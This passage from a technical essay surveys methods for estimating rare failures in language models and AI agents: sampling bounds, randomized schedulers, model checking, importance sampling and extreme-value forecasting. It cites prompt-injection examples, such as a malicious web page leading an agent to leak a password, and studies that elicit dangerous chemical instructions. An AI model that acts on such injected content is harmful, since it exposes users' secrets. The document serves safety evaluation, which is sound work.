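| Probability of failure | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time at 1,000 runs a day |
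|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 8 years |

If a failure never occurs in 29,956 runs, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its probability is at most 1 in 10,000 per run. A company whose agents carry out a million tasks a day could still see 100 such failures daily. Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 to within 10 percent of its value takes about 3.8 million runs.

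These figures apply only to the tasks that were sampled, so thirty thousand runs of one task provide little information about others. An attacker will also look for inputs that no test included. To estimate how often its models misbehave, OpenAI simulates prompts like those from real use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that this method also becomes imprecise when a behavior is rare enough.

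### Remembering states with a few bits

When explicit search fails, it is usually because the set of visited states fills the memory. Gerard Holzmann's bitstate hashing, from the late 1980s, saves much of that memory by replacing the stored states with a long row of bits, all 0 at first. For each state the search reaches, a hash function computes two positions in the row from the state's content, and the program sets both bits to 1. If both are already 1, the program assumes it has seen the state before.

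Other states may already have set the two bits that mark a new state as visited. The search then wrongly assumes it has seen the new state and skips it, along with everything it could reach only through that state. Any error the search reports is real, because it followed an actual path to it, but it may miss others.

One gigabyte can store 10 million states in full if each takes 100 bytes. With two bits per state, the same memory can handle a billion. Even near the end of the search, the chance of wrongly skipping a new state is only about 5 percent.

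Bitstate hashing does not help with an agent whose histories never recur. The search never reaches the same state twice, so any state it skipped would be one it had not seen.

### Random schedules with a guarantee

Choosing the next thread by coin toss can be a poor way to test parallel programs. Suppose an error occurs only if thread 1 finishes 20 steps before thread 2 takes its first. A fair coin produces this order about once in a million runs. Biasing the coin toward thread 1 would expose this error sooner, but would almost never expose a similar error that requires thread 2 to finish 20 steps before thread 1 starts.

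In *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues (2010) solved this problem with random priorities. They define the depth of a concurrency bug as the smallest number of ordering constraints enough to trigger it. A bug in which one thread uses an object before another has created it has depth 1, because only the order of these two events matters.

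The error in which an agent booked a flight for an outdated date has depth 2, because the agent must read the date before the other agent changes it, and the change must come before the booking. The deadlock over the contract and budget files also has depth 2, because each agent must take its first file before the other agent asks for it.

To look for bugs of depth d in a program with n threads and at most k steps, the scheduler does the following:

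1. Give the threads random priorities.
2. Choose d − 1 of the k steps at random as change points.
3. Always run the thread with the highest priority that is able to move. When a thread reaches a change point, lower its priority below all the initial ones.

Each run finds a given bug of depth d with probability at least:

1 / (n · k^(d−1))

In the flight booking example, the agent that changes the date must not do so before the booking agent reads it. This is guaranteed if the agent that changes the date has the lowest initial priority, which happens with probability 1/n. The booking agent must then lose its priority between reading the date and booking. In the worst case, only one of the k steps is the right place for this change, which gives the factor 1/k. A bug of depth 3 needs two change points in the right places, so the factor becomes 1/k².

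With 10 threads and 1,000 steps, each run is guaranteed at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a bug of depth 2, and a 1 in 10 million chance for depth 3. A 95 percent chance of finding the bug therefore takes about 30,000 runs at depth 2 and 30 million at depth 3. If only one of the roughly 10^1000 possible schedules were faulty, no random method could do much better than guessing.

In practice, the scheduler counts only synchronization operations, such as taking a lock. Counting 50 of these instead of 1,000 steps improves the guarantees to 1 in 500 and 1 in 25,000. Many bugs are also easier to find than the worst case, because any one of several change points would trigger them. Burckhardt and colleagues found all the known bugs in their six benchmarks, two new ones, and one previously unknown bug each in Mozilla and Internet Explorer.

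### What depth could mean for an agent

The scheduler could test several agents that share data if a harness controlled which agent acts next. With two agents and 100 tool calls in total, a conflict of depth 2 would appear in at least 1 in 200 runs, assuming the models' outputs always make the conflict possible. If they do so in only a tenth of runs, the guarantee falls to 1 in 2,000.

A single agent has no competing threads, so its failures need a different measure. One could count the unusual events that a failure requires, though this extends the idea and is not established. A password leak requires one such event if reading a malicious web page is enough to cause it, and two if a security tool must also time out after the page arrives.

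A tester could insert d events into a run at random. With m kinds of event and k possible steps, the chance of inserting the right events at the right steps is at least 1/(m·k)^d. For 10 kinds and 50 steps, this bound is 1 in 500 for one event and 1 in 250,000 for two.

But an agent may not fail even when the right events occur, whereas any schedule that meets all the constraints triggers a concurrency bug. If the model fails with probability q once those events occur, we have to multiply the guarantee by q, which is usually unknown. The wording of a web page may also matter, and there are far more than ten possible wordings. We don't know whether most agent failures require only one or two unusual events.

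### Checking a model in every state it reaches

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* checks a language model by querying it in every state it can reach, instead of sampling. Its experiments used three small tasks and five models with up to 7 billion parameters. The last column gives the result for a policy trained for the task by reinforcement learning.

| Failure | States reached by language models | Probability with language models | Trained policy |
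|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi runs out of fuel | 6–11 | 0% for two models, 100% for three | 0% |
| Walker on ice falls into water | 4–17 | 0% for one model, 96–98% for four | 18% |
| Trader goes bankrupt | 48–691 | 0% for three models, 15% for one, no result for one | 0% |

On the four-by-four ice grid, Mistral met the safety requirement by never falling into the water, but it never finished the task. It reached only four positions, too few to get from the start to the goal in the opposite corner. The numbers of states and transitions match those of a model that always answers "up" and slides along the top edge forever.

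Generating the language models' answers took most of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, needed more than four hours for the 17 states of the ice task and had not finished the trading task after five hours.

The models received only the current position as input. If the input had also included their earlier moves, the tool would have had to check far more states, because 20 moves on the ice, with up to three outcomes each, can produce about 3.5 billion histories.

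### Enumerating the likely texts

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) enumerates the texts a model may write. PCTL is a temporal logic with probabilities. At each position, the paper's tool, LLMChecker, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold α or it has kept k tokens. It puts the other tokens into a single "rest" state, where the search ends. It repeats this for each text it has kept, up to a fixed length. A model checker then computes the probability of reaching a text with a given feature.

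In one experiment, Mistral-7B continued the words "The player won because" for five tokens, with α = 0.8 and k = 15. The model checker handled up to 260,351 states, and building and checking the state model took over 13 hours. A male term appeared with probability 3.65 percent and a female term with probability 0.30 percent.

These figures are lower bounds, because the texts in the rest states may also contain such terms. If the kept tokens cover exactly 80 percent of the probability at every position, the complete five-token texts cover 0.8^5, or 33 percent. The other 67 percent is unexamined, so the true probability of a male term could be anywhere from 3.65 to about 71 percent.

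A higher token limit produces more states. In a two-token test with Gemma-2B, Gross and colleagues compared limits of 9 and 32,000 tokens, both with α = 0.9. The larger limit increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637 and changed the result from 0.4 to 0.5 percent.

To cover 90 percent of the probability for an agent step of 500 tokens, α would have to be about 0.9998 at each position. Even with only two tokens at each position, the tool would have to examine 2^500 texts (about 3 × 10^150). The tool gives texts with the same features separate states, so it cannot combine different wordings of the same action.

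### Making rare failures more common

A single answer can also give a false impression of how a model handles a request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6 percent of them harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

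Drawing 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then sampled from this unsafe version. To correct for the change, they weighted each harmful answer by p/q, where p is the original model's probability of giving that answer and q is the unsafe version's.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 answers and the unsafe version once in 10. Of 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 50 are harmful. If each of these is 1,000 times less likely in the original, each counts as 0.001 of a harmful answer, and together they count as 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives the correct estimate of 1 in 10,000. In the experiments, this method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

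The estimate requires access to the model's weights and a reliable way to recognize harmful answers, and it applies only to the exact wording of the request. For one request to Phi-4, the probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19 percent with the worst of 25 rewordings, none of which was designed as an attack.

Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that do not reason before they answer. They also give a formula for conversations, which multiplies the corrections for all turns. This could make estimates unreliable for long agent runs. If each of 50 steps contributes a factor of 0.7 or 1.3, the total correction can range from about 2 × 10^−8 to 500,000, and a few runs may determine the whole estimate.

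### Forecasting the most dangerous query

Even a perfect estimate for every tested request leaves open what the untested ones will do. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the most dangerous queries in a small test. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior. They convert it to a score:

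ψ = −log(−log p)

They then plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that these points often lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of queries.

Suppose one query in 100 has at least a 10^−8 probability of eliciting a failure, and one in 1,000 has at least a 10^−4 probability. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in queries. If this pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 10^−2, and the worst of 100,000 about 10^−1. Developers could therefore use a test with 1,000 queries to predict a failure that would almost certainly not occur during the test.

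The main experiments used queries meant to elicit instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model, the figure was 72 percent. The new method forecast too low a value 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

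Many queries that are each unlikely to elicit a failure can together make one likely. If 10,000 queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63 percent. The researchers therefore forecast this total risk as well as the risk from the worst query.

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that the test is large enough to show the shape of the distribution's tail. They checked forecasts only for query sets up to 1,000 times as large as the test. Most experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a more precise way to measure individual probabilities, which could then be used in such forecasts.

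### When the test lacks a kind of input

A straight line fitted to the known queries cannot predict a kind of query that the test does not contain. In one experiment in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), a model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32 percent of the prompts were optimized attacks, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The forecast described the ordinary prompts but did not account for the attacks.

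Problems also occurred with real user prompts marked as toxic. Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example with a small model, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

One proposal is to train the model to make the forecast more accurate. Training repeatedly splits a set of inputs into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment, then adjusts the model to reduce the forecast error. The main method ignores adjustments that would raise an input's risk score, so that the model doesn't become more predictable by becoming more dangerous.

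This reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment. The error fell by a factor of 14 for an agent that had to avoid traps on a grid, where about 0.15 percent of the layouts contained many traps. On the toxic prompts, a version that changed the model as little as possible reduced the error by a factor of 3.2. The trained language models had at most 8 billion parameters. Training can improve only on kinds of input that someone has thought to include.

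For a tool-using agent, each query would be a task, and its elicitation probability would be the chance that a run of that task ends in a violation. Measuring a chance of 1 in 10,000 by ordinary sampling would take tens of thousands of runs per task, so in practice the forecast would need a score that takes less computation and measures how close a run came to failing.

### Do most errors show up in small cases?

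The small-scope hypothesis holds that most errors in a design appear in some small instance of it. Daniel Jackson based the modelling tool Alloy on this idea. The user chooses a limit, such as three processes and three files, and Alloy searches all cases up to that size. Bounded model checking limits the number of steps, on the similar assumption that most errors appear in short runs.

Several errors described earlier fit the hypothesis. The faulty lock needs only two processes, and the concurrency anomalies that Khan formalized need at most two agents and four operations. Studies of real software also support it. In 2008, Shan Lu and colleagues examined 105 concurrency bugs in four large open-source programs and found that controlling the order of events in two threads was enough to trigger 96 percent of them. In 2014, Ding Yuan and colleagues studied 198 failures of distributed data systems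 and found that 98 percent could occur with three or fewer computers.

Both studies looked at errors that people had found and understood, which may favor errors with small causes. An error that involves few components can also take many steps to reach. The DynamoDB error at Amazon took 35 steps, and a single 64-bit counter may fail only at its highest value.

Short agent runs can be used to predict how often long ones fail if the risk of failure is the same at every step. If that risk is 1 in 10,000, a tester could measure that ten-step runs fail about 0.1 percent of the time and calculate that 1,000-step runs fail about 9.5 percent of the time.

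An agent's context grows as it works, and its behavior may change with it. Suppose the context window holds 200,000 tokens, each step adds 500, and the harness deletes the oldest text when the window is full. After 400 steps, the harness starts deleting the agent's original instructions. If the risk of failure is zero until then and 1 percent per step afterwards, 100-step runs will never reveal the problem, however many are run, but 63 percent of 500-step runs will fail.

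A tester can avoid part of this problem by saving the context and environment at several points in long runs and starting short runs from those points. Multilevel splitting uses the same idea to find rare failures. Suppose a password leak has four stages: the agent reads a malicious page, opens the password file, writes a message containing the password, and sends it. If the agent has a 1 in 10 chance of completing each stage after completing the one before, the chance of a leak is 1 in 10,000.

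The tester starts 1,000 runs and saves the roughly 100 that read the page. The tester then starts another 1,000 runs from those saved, keeps the ones that open the file, and so on. After about 4,000 partial runs, around 100 have leaked the password. 4,000 ordinary runs would probably contain no leak. The tester multiplies the four measured fractions to estimate the probability of a leak.

Restarting runs from saved points works only if the tester knows the stages and can restore the environment. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that methods which deliberately cause many severe failures can be dangerous even during an evaluation, so the message should go to a simulated mail server. The restarted runs explore only what can follow from the saved situations. If none of the original runs filled the context window, the restarted runs will not show what the agent does when it loses its instructions,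 unless they continue long enough to fill it.
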